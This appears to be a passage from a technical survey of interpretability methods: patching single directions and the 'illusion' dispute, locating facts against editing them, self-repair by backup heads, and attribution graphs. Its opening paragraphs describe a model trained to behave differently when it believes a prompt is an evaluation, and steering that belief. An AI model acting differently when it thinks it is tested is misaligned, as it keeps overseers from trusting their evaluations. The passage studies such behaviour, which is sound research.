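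TH-16 is the difference between average activations on prompts that describe an evaluation and prompts that describe ordinary use. On user chats, it detected the model's belief no better than chance, yet it was the best direction for steering. Steering towards evaluation raised the rate of the sign on those chats from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering towards ordinary use lowered it to 0.9%. Because the effects were opposite, general disruption is unlikely to explain them. The direction apparently influences whether the model treats a prompt as a test, while the natural differences between prompts show up elsewhere in the activations.

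Donnelly and colleagues built every detector from the original model, before the training that planted the behaviour, so the low scores don't show that the information is missing from the trained model's activations. A probe trained directly on the section sign might find it. Their comparison did not include SAE features, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better.

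## Patching one direction against patching the whole component

Two patching experiments on the same activation can conflict. Replacing one direction in a component's activation can change the model's answer even though replacing the whole activation, including that direction, does not. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explained how this happens and called it an interpretability illusion. Researchers who had developed a leading method for finding such directions rejected the label.

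### Finding a direction to patch

An activation usually carries many kinds of information at once, so a researcher who wants to locate a single variable may patch only part of it. Let $h_B$ be the activation in the run under study, $h_A$ the activation on another prompt, and $v$ a vector of length 1. The patched activation is

$$h' = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v .$$

The patched activation has the same projection on $v$ as $h_A$ and matches $h_B$ in every direction perpendicular to $v$. To patch a subspace with several dimensions, the researcher puts perpendicular unit vectors that span it into the columns of a matrix $P$ and adds $PP^\top(h_A - h_B)$ to $h_B$.

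Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds the direction by optimisation. The researcher first hypothesises that the model computes some variable. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the variable might record whether the repeated name came first or second. The hypothesis predicts how the model should answer if this variable took its value from another prompt. DAS patches between many pairs of prompts along a trial direction and adjusts the direction by gradient descent to bring the model's answers closer to the predictions, while the model's weights stay fixed. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer.

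A linear probe can find information that is decodable but unused. DAS may have a similar problem even though it learns from the model's output, because its training only ensures that the patch has an effect. The model may never use the direction without the patch.

### Two directions that only work together

Suppose an activation has two entries, $(a, b)$, where $a$ is 1 for some prompts and $-1$ for others, while $b$ is 0 for every prompt. Later layers ignore $a$ and output $b$. A researcher runs a prompt with activation $(1, 0)$ and patches in values from a prompt with activation $(-1, 0)$.

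| What the researcher patches | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | $(-1, 0)$ | 0 |
| The direction $(1, 0)$ | $(-1, 0)$ | 0 |
| The direction $(0, 1)$ | $(1, 0)$ | 0 |
| The direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(0, -1)$ | $-1$ |
| The direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(0, 1)$ | $+1$ |

In the fourth row, the two activations have projections of $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$ on the direction. The difference is $-\sqrt2$, so the patch adds $-\sqrt2 \cdot (1,1)/\sqrt2 = (-1,-1)$ and the result is $(0, -1)$.

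Makelov and colleagues call a direction like $a$ disconnected, because no value along it affects the output. They call a direction like $b$ dormant if swapping in values from other ordinary inputs does almost nothing, but some other values would change the output substantially. A successful patch needs a direction on which the two prompts differ and along which a change affects the output. Here the prompts differ along $a$, and changes along $b$ affect the output. If the patched direction makes an angle $\varphi$ with the $a$ axis, the patched value of $b$ is $-2\cos\varphi\sin\varphi = -\sin 2\varphi$. This is zero along either axis and largest in size at 45 degrees, so a search for large effects will select an equal mixture of $a$ and $b$.

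No ordinary input produces the activation $(0, -1)$. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathway" for a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs of a given kind but influences behaviour during an intervention. Such pathways can be harmless, but they can also undermine claims about how the model normally works.

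### Name order in GPT-2 small

MLP blocks have many dimensions in which this effect can occur. In GPT-2 small, each block computes 3,072 hidden numbers and multiplies them by an output matrix to get the 768 numbers that it adds to the residual stream. The hidden activation therefore has at least 2,304 disconnected dimensions.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the direction that represents name order in the IOI task. They patched between prompts that differed only in whether "Mary" or "John" came first, so a successful patch should make the model choose the wrong name. They used DAS at the last token, on the hidden activation of the MLP block in layer 8 (counting from 0) and on the residual stream after that layer. Both are between the S-inhibition heads, which produce the signal about name order, and the name mover heads, which use it. They tested each direction on sentences with new names,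 objects, places and templates.

The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and the wrong name, as a percentage of its original size. When the reduction exceeds 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name. The other two columns show the share of answers that changed to the wrong name.

| Patched activation | MLP block: reduction | MLP block: answers changed | Residual stream: reduction | Residual stream: answers changed |
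|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | $-8\%$ | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of the DAS direction | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Disconnected part of the DAS direction | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching the whole MLP block made the model slightly more confident in the right name, while patching one direction in it removed nearly half of the model's preference for that name. Most of that effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues patched only the connected part of the direction, which can affect the block's output through the output matrix. The connected part had a length of about 0.75 and the disconnected part about 0.65, close to the equal mixture in the small example. Prompts with different name orders were much further apart along the disconnected part than along the connected part.

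Every direction in the residual stream can affect at least one later component, so they counted a direction as disconnected if the three name mover heads could not read it when computing their attention. Removing the disconnected part of the DAS direction made little difference. They also computed, without DAS, the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, against about 0.03 for random vectors, and patching along it reduced the logit difference by 111.5%. The S-inhibition heads write to the DAS direction, as the known circuit predicts.

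The MLP result is probably not specific to layer 8. If one component writes a feature into the residual stream and another reads it several layers later, every MLP block in between receives the feature as input. The block's hidden activation will then usually vary with the feature, including along disconnected directions. Its output matrix can also write along the feature's direction, given the right hidden activation. These two conditions are enough to produce a result like the one in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues found a stronger direction of this kind after replacing the block's weights with random matrices, so finding one is not evidence that training gave the block a role in the task.

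### Locating a fact and editing it

The same geometry may explain a conflict over where models store facts. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to locate facts. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", added noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", and restored the original activations at a few layers to see how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back. They found the largest average effects in early MLP layers and developed ROME, which changes a fact by editing the output matrix of one such layer.

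Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether tracing predicts which layer to edit for each fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly, and used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at nine layers. They measured an edit's success by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between success and the tracing effect was $-0.13$. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

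The correlation is less surprising given that ROME almost always works. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had the same noisy input and the same goal as the tracing experiment.

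Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model accumulates at other layers. The tracing and editing results could then both be correct, because tracing would show where activations carry a fact on the way to the answer, and editing would show where a change can replace it.

Makelov and colleagues describe a mechanism shared by one-direction patches and ROME edits. Patching along $v$ in an MLP block with output matrix $W$ changes the block's output by $(v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,Wv$. A ROME edit replaces $W$ with $W + ab^\top$, which changes the output on activation $x$ by $(b^\top x)\,a$. In both cases, the output changes along one fixed direction, by an amount that depends on one projection of the activation. An edit can therefore read the subject's identity from a part of the activation that the original matrix ignored and use it to write a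 new answer. The layer needs to contain information about the subject but doesn't need to store the fact.

Makelov et al. approximated each ROME edit in GPT-2 XL with an intervention along one direction. The approximation was close in layers 20 to 35, but every success score fell below 0.001 when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, which doesn't affect the MLP's output. Separately, they used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find directions that would make the model give one landmark's location for another. Patching along these directions often succeeded, but patching the whole MLP activation or only the connected part of the direction had little effect.

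None of this is a problem for editing, because an edit is supposed to change the model. But a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact, as Hase and colleagues had already warned.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They argue that an activation can vary in directions that the next matrix ignores, and that a faithful representation spread over many neurons will often include some of those directions. They regard what Makelov and colleagues found as facts about how representations are distributed.

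They also argue that testing a direction by removing its disconnected part rejects good directions. Their example is a toy network from the original paper, which maps an input $x$ to the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3 = x$. Makelov and colleagues treat $h_3$ as the faithful direction and $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ as the illusory one. The $h_3$ direction, $(0,0,1)$, is the sum of a disconnected part, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, which doesn't affect the output, and a connected part, $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along $h_3$ gives 5, as it should, but patching with only the connected part gives 1.8.

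This result depends on the length of the connected part. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before patching, which removes the loss here, although Wu and colleagues believe it would make the loss larger. The rescaled part is $(0,2,1)/\sqrt5$, the two activations differ by $4/\sqrt5$ along it, and the output weights have a projection of $\sqrt5$ on it, so the output rises by 4 and reaches 5. The test is still no use in this network, because the output is a single number and there is only one connected direction. The direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ has the same connected part after rescaling, so it passes too. In GPT-2 small, where the block's output has 768 dimensions, the test did distinguish the MLP direction from the one in the residual stream.

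The toy network also has more than one valid description. If we rotate the axes so that the supposedly illusory direction becomes a coordinate, the network computes $x - x + x$, and either positive term can count as the place where it copies the input. Makelov and colleagues accept that their labels are arbitrary here. But they reply that in a real transformer, a rotation that made the MLP direction look natural would have to mix the MLP block's activation with the residual stream, even though attention heads and MLP blocks seem to do different kinds of work.

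Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from real models is weak. Patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything because DAS reached about 85% in their own study of another model. They add that a large percentage reduction in the logit difference can mean very little. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50% but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so three components that each removed half of the model's preference would together change its answer. The original preference was also large, with odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name.

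Their criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so DAS only had to find a direction that produced one answer. Such a direction would probably not work for other facts. The experiment shows that a patch can create the effect, but it is not a typical use of DAS.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, they got nearly the same accuracies, about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP block, so the two groups agree about where the name order is. Atticus Geiger, who led the work on DAS and co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the version that Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published at a conference under the same title.

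### Evidence that could separate the two readings

The MLP block in layer 8 may play no part in the task, and the one-direction patch then creates a pathway. Or the block may contain two subspaces that both carry the name order and normally cancel each other, as the last two rows of the $(a, b)$ table do. Patching the whole block can't distinguish these explanations, because the net effect would be zero under both.

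If the cancelling subspaces are real, they should stop cancelling on some ordinary inputs, or a later component should respond to one of them alone. Researchers could look for either without patching. If the two parts cancel on every input, as in the $(a, b)$ example, the second explanation adds no predictions about the model's normal behaviour to those of the first. Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation unlikely because it would have to be nearly exact and present in many MLP blocks at once. Their result with random weights also counts against it.

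Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, supply a more general analysis. Let $\Delta = h_A - h_B$, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output measure with respect to the activation. To a first approximation, patching along a unit vector $d$ changes the output by $(w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta)$. Adding this up over a full set of perpendicular directions gives $w^\top\Delta$, the effect of patching the whole activation. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining directions push the output back. The largest effect that any single direction can have is

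$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(w^\top\Delta + \|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\right).$$

In the $(a, b)$ example, $w = (0,1)$ and $\Delta = (-2, 0)$, so patching the whole component has an effect of 0, while patching only the best direction has an effect of 1.

Whether DAS finds a direction with a larger effect than the whole component depends on its training objective. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it on the last residual stream activation before the output, where patching the whole vector has the same effect as changing the whole input. With the usual cross-entropy objective, which rewards a higher probability for the intended answer, the learned direction had a median effect of 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole vector, depending on the model. When they instead trained DAS to match the whole vector's effect, from the same starting points, the effects of the learned directions differed from it by a median of 3.0%.

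Patching one direction could also have a larger effect than patching the whole component for a legitimate reason. In some of Tanyel and Ayvaz's prompt pairs, the subject changed from "senators" to "minister", so the noun and its number changed together. If the change of noun pushed the output the other way, patching the whole component would understate the effect of number. They checked this with pairs that changed only the number, and the direction's effect was still 1.20 to 2.14 times that of the whole component, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 times before. Changing only the noun had no effect on average.

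Tanyel and Ayvaz then patched the residual streams of six small models, one token position at one layer at a time. Patching a direction found by DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, patching the direction changed the output although patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the whole input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held later attention weights at their unpatched values, the summed effect at these places fell by 75%. A learned direction can make later heads attend more to the patched token, even where the natural difference between the prompts doesn't.

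These results weaken Makelov and colleagues' recommendation to run DAS on the residual stream, which they made because earlier components cannot bypass it at a given token. Later heads can still read other tokens, and a patch can change which ones they attend to. Makelov and colleagues also recommended checking what a direction does inside the model instead of relying on the final output alone, and that advice still holds. Tanyel and Ayvaz propose reporting the effect of the whole activation beside every learned effect, attributing any excess to the training objective, and repeating the patch with attention held fixed.

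However, comparing effect sizes is not enough to identify an illusory direction. In the toy network, patching the illusory direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ has exactly the same effect as patching the whole activation, so the comparison would miss it. Patching the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated in GPT-2 small had a larger effect than patching the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%), so part of the direction's effect probably comes from the optimisation. The best evidence that this direction represents name order is that the S-inhibition heads write to it and the name movers read it.

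## Direct effect against ablation: heads that take over when another is removed

Patching a single direction can exaggerate a component's role. Removing a whole component often understates its role, because the output may barely change even though the component contributed a great deal to it. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name mover heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

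### Two ways to measure a head's importance

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can split the answer's score into one term per component. Apart from a constant,

$$m = \sum_i a_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{u \cdot c_i}{\sigma}.$$

Here $c_i$ is component $i$'s output at the last token, $u$ is the model's fixed vector for the answer token, and $\sigma$ is the factor by which the final normalisation divides the stream. The term $a_i$ is the component's direct effect, the amount the score would fall if the component's output became zero while $\sigma$ and all the other outputs kept their normal values.

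The total effect is the change in the score when a researcher ablates the component and lets the later ones respond. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, expected it to be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation also deprives later components of an input they may need. In language models it is often much smaller, as in this made-up example:

| Contribution to the answer's score | Intact model | Head removed, later components held fixed | Head removed, later components respond |
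|---|---|---|---|
| The head | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Later components | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Total score | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.6 |

The head's direct effect is 2.0, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.4, because the later components add 1.6 more than before. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this difference self-repair and compute it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta m - \Delta a_{\text{head}} = -0.4 - (-2.0) = 1.6 .$$

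### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

To find out what had replaced the name movers, Wang and colleagues knocked them out and repeated the search for heads with a direct effect on the output. The eight strongest are the circuit's backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these had resembled name movers, two had attended to both names equally and copied both, one had attended mostly to the first mention of the subject, and one had seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so trains it to work with parts missing.

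McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on 15 other prompts in turn.

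For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. Ablating attention layer 18, for instance, made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the most probable token, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

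Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They resample-ablated heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-7B, using up to a million tokens per model, and looked at the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest. In every model, later components compensated for many late-layer heads, but rarely in full, and the amount varied widely from token to token. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the original direct effect, so removing the head raised the correct token's score. Rushing and Nanda give no overall share of the direct effect that was compensated, because dividing by a direct effect near zero produces extreme values.

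Both measurements were correct in all of these experiments. The direct effect is what a head contributed in the intact run, while the total effect is what the model loses without it. The mistake was to assume that components act independently, which would have made the two numbers interchangeable.

### Where the missing score comes from

Part of the repair involves no component at all. A head's output often points the same way as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The final normalisation then divides by a smaller factor $\sigma'$, which enlarges every remaining contribution. For a head with no components after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

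$$\Delta m = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right) m + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta a_{\text{head}} .$$

If the score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02, then removing the head lowers the score by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in the normalisation factor offsets more than a third of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda could isolate the repair due to normalisation in Pythia because the attention heads and MLP block in each layer run in parallel. No component follows a head in the last layer, so any repair there must come from normalisation. For heads in earlier layers, they added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP blocks and attributed the remaining repair to normalisation. On average, normalisation repaired about 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as a rough indication because each token's share had to be clipped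 to between 0 and 100% to get a usable average.

Later components can also suppress the answer less when a head is removed. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the score, and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 1.6. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.4, as in the table. But here no other component has taken over the head's work, because the head and the neuron together contributed only 0.4 before the removal.

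In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) traced this behaviour to one of the two negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small. If earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers the token's score. When ablation removes the earlier prediction, the head no longer lowers the score, which explained 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task. Rushing and Nanda found MLP neurons that act similarly. The neuron that contributed most to the repair typically had a negative direct effect before the ablation and a less negative one afterwards. However, the neurons responsible for the repair differed from prompt to prompt. For one Pythia-160M head, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

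Backup heads work differently because they add to the answer. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers from the IOI circuit. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backup heads at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The backup heads therefore did some of the repair, but most of the original preference for the right name remained even when they were held fixed.

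Gong and colleagues also repeated the ablations with the normalisation factors fixed at their normal values. The backup heads' importance still grew about 80% as much, so normalisation was not the main cause.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured all these sources in one experiment. They removed heads that retrieve the correct name in IOI sentences and split the resulting fall in the logit difference, $H$, into

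$$H = D - R - B - N .$$

$D$ is the summed direct effect of the removed heads, $R$ is the reduction in suppression by copy suppression heads, $B$ is the change in all other components, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation. Removing ten heads in GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of repair. Copy suppression heads accounted for 0.32 and the other components for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. The equation is exact, but its terms don't completely separate the mechanisms, because $B$ includes both MLP neurons that suppress less and heads that add more.

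### Less repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. They removed about 0.8 logits of direct effect from each and measured how far the logit difference fell. They repeated the test while holding the main backup heads at their normal outputs, and again while also holding the copy suppression heads. The share repaired in this table is $(D - H)/D$.

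| Parameters | Direct effect removed | Fall in logit difference | Share repaired | Fall with backups held | Fall with backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | $-0.067$ | 108% | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| 1B | 0.795 | $-0.226$ | 128% | $-0.125$ | 0.815 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | $-0.027$ | 104% | 0.354 | 0.464 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 46% | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 32% | 0.675 | 0.905 |
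| 12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 32% | 0.878 | 1.018 |

Removing the heads slightly increased the logit difference in favor of the correct name in the three smallest models, while the two largest recovered only about a third of the lost logit difference. One reason is that the smaller models have more suppression to release. In the intact 410M model, copy suppression heads lower the logit difference by about 1.1, a quarter of its size, compared with 0.2, or 5%, in the 12B model.

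Backup heads still matter in the larger models. At 12B, holding them fixed increased the damage by 0.30 logits, although the summed response of all the remaining heads was only 0.07. Some heads may add to the answer while others subtract from it, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested this.

These results make the older figures hard to generalise. McGrath and colleagues measured the 70% figure for whole attention layers in one model answering factual prompts, and the Pythia results come from one templated task. Whether repair keeps shrinking beyond 12 billion parameters is unknown.

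### A reaction or a standing response

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that later components respond to the signal all the time, and that an ablation merely reveals this. The word "repair" suggests instead that a component switches on when another fails. Deleting a component gives only two measurements of a later one, before and after, which isn't enough to tell whether the later component switches on or responds in proportion to the signal.

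Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually. Four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had to judge statements as true or false, and each statement had a partner with the opposite answer. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a dose $\lambda$, where 1 is the neuron's normal value, $-1$ is its value on the partner statement and 0 is the midpoint. Between these limits, the contribution of a later component $r$ was close to a straight line:

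$$E_r(\lambda) = b_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight if its slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, which means it contributes more as the signal weakens. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and $-1$, and the predictions at doses of $\pm\frac12$ were typically off by 9% of the component's range. Of 81 later directions they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

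The straight lines are good evidence against a switch, at least within the tested range. They are weaker evidence that self-repair has a single explanation, because a negative slope could come from either a neuron that subtracts less or a backup head that adds more. Ahmad and colleagues also studied mainly one task, and chose directions whose output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

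Their dose scale also shows why ablation methods can disagree. Setting a neuron to the value $v$ gives a dose of $\lambda = 2(m_0 - v)/\Delta$, where $m_0$ is the midpoint of its two values and $\Delta$ is the partner value minus the normal one. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, then $m_0$ is 2, $\Delta$ is $-2$, and zero ablation gives a dose of $-2$. This pushes the neuron well past its value for "false" rather than removing the signal for "true". If the two values were 3 and $-3$, zero ablation would give a dose of 0 and remove the signal exactly.

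### Could the ablations cause the repair?

Rushing and Nanda suggest that many cases of self-repair may be side effects of unnatural interventions. Like a patch along a single direction, an ablation can produce activations that no input would. Rushing and Nanda had assumed that models repair themselves purposefully until they found that normalisation accounted for part of the effect. On the tokens where one Pythia-160M head had its highest direct effect, the normalisation factor shrank 91% of the time under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

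Unnatural ablations probably don't explain all of the compensation. Ahmad and colleagues found their straight lines at doses between two values that the neurons take on real statements, and normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. This is far below the earlier 30%, perhaps because swapping in a partner's value doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way deleting an output does. Gong and colleagues found that the response in GPT-2 small was specific to the name movers. When removing another set of three heads did similar damage, it did not expose the backup heads.

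Self-repair also occurs when heads are damaged but still running. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit numbers, a common way to compress models. The heads' direct effect fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. They deliberately chose a poor rounding scheme, so the size of the loss is not typical of practical compression.

The best evidence that backup heads have an ordinary function is that Rushing and Nanda saw backup name movers copying names on more general text without any ablation. They propose that each layer corrects whatever is still wrong with the prediction in the residual stream. If an early head has already copied the name, later heads that can do the same have nothing left to correct. This would explain why the later heads start copying when the early head is removed, even though heads are never removed in normal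 use. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups also began to copy names. However, they observed informally that previous token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, so the idea can't cover every kind of head.

### What a small ablation effect can hide

Rushing and Nanda think that partial repair is often tolerable in a search for circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and remain visible even if an ablation understates their effect. Components of middling importance are more likely to be missed. A search that removes one head at a time can also miss a backup, since removing a backup does little while the main heads are working. The same problem arises in tests of search methods on planted circuits when either of two paths is enough to produce the answer.

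To find heads that take over when others are removed, Gong and colleagues measure each head's ablation effect in the intact model and again after removing a known set of heads, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. In GPT-2 small, this ranking identified the eight backup heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. The researcher must already know which heads to remove. On eight other models, the method found heads that completed a circuit better than randomly chosen heads, but it beat simply choosing more induction heads on only five of them.

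## Attribution graphs tested by intervention

Direct effects split the score of a model's answer into one contribution per component. An attribution graph also breaks down the steps in between. Its nodes are the transcoder features active on one prompt, and its arrows record how much each feature contributed to later features and to the next token. These contributions are computed on an imitation of the model, so every path in the graph is a hypothesis until someone tests it on the original model.

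### How researchers build a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses. The first step is to train a transcoder. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) reads the residual stream at one layer and imitates the output of that layer's MLP block with a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature also reads from one layer, but it contributes to the imitated output of that layer's block and of every later one:

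$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell\right), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^k .$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream, $a^\ell$ lists the feature activations at layer $\ell$, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the imitated output. JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. The training objective combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, as for an SAE. The largest CLTs had 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

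A replacement model uses the imitated outputs in place of the MLP blocks. The replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most probable next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They run the original model, record its attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token) and its normalisation factors, and hold both fixed. They also add an error term at every layer and token, equal to the difference between the block's real output and the imitation. The local replacement model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt. The correction guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

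With attention and normalisation fixed, the features affect one another linearly up to each feature's threshold. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ sums the effects of its output directions on the target's input direction, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The incoming edges add up to the target's value before the threshold. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 3.0 from a "Dallas" feature with activation 2 and weight 1.5, $-1.0$ from another feature and 0.5 from an error term. Its value is 2.5. The researcher can trace the first two contributions further back but not the third, because error terms have no inputs.

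Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. In the example, the shares are 67%, 22% and 11%. If the matrix $A$ now holds these shares, the influence of one node on another over paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

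Researchers prune an attribution graph by keeping the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes. They then group features with related roles into supernodes by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, one path leads from Dallas features through Texas features to features that promote "Austin", and another leads directly from Dallas features to the answer.

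### What a perturbation can confirm

To test a path, the researchers change the activations of a group of features in the original model, often to the negative of their normal value. They recompute the MLP outputs over a range of layers with these altered activations, then hold those outputs fixed while the later layers respond. Adding each feature's contribution at every layer instead could count its effect twice, since a change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3.

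Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "Austin" features but barely affected the features for saying a capital, as the graph predicted. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a version of the prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

Some of these confirmations are automatic. If feature B reads from the residual stream within the edited range, and attention is fixed, then changing feature A changes B by the amount on the edge between them, because both numbers come from the same multiplication. So on a path from A to B to C to an output word, only the changes in C and the word test the graph. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

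Ameisen and colleagues also tested whole graphs on 20 prompts by ablating each feature in turn and recording how much the later features changed. The influence calculated from the graph had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured change. They ignored the sign of the effects, and each edit covered the feature's own layer and the next two, so some of the agreement probably comes from edges that were almost certain to pass the test. Influence over all paths predicted effects on the output better than direct edges alone or the feature's activation did.

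In a more demanding test, the same perturbation was applied to the original model and the local replacement model, and the resulting changes were compared layer by layer. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These discrepancies compounded over later layers. The direction of the changes drifted gradually, while their size could become very inaccurate, perhaps because the local replacement model keeps its normalisation factors fixed. Larger CLTs were slightly less accurate. PLTs predicted direction about as well, and their squared error was lower after one layer but grew somewhat faster in the largest PLTs. A graph is therefore more reliable for a feature's effect on the next layer than for its effect at the end of a long chain.

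The case studies look more successful than these measurements suggest, partly because their tests were coarser. The researchers changed whole supernodes, checked mainly whether effects went in the predicted direction, and usually reported the range of layers with the largest effect. They also needed strong edits. On a prompt the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", reversing the feature for saying an "A" in second place had little effect until the edit was five times as strong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism. Edits this strong may also push activations outside their normal range.

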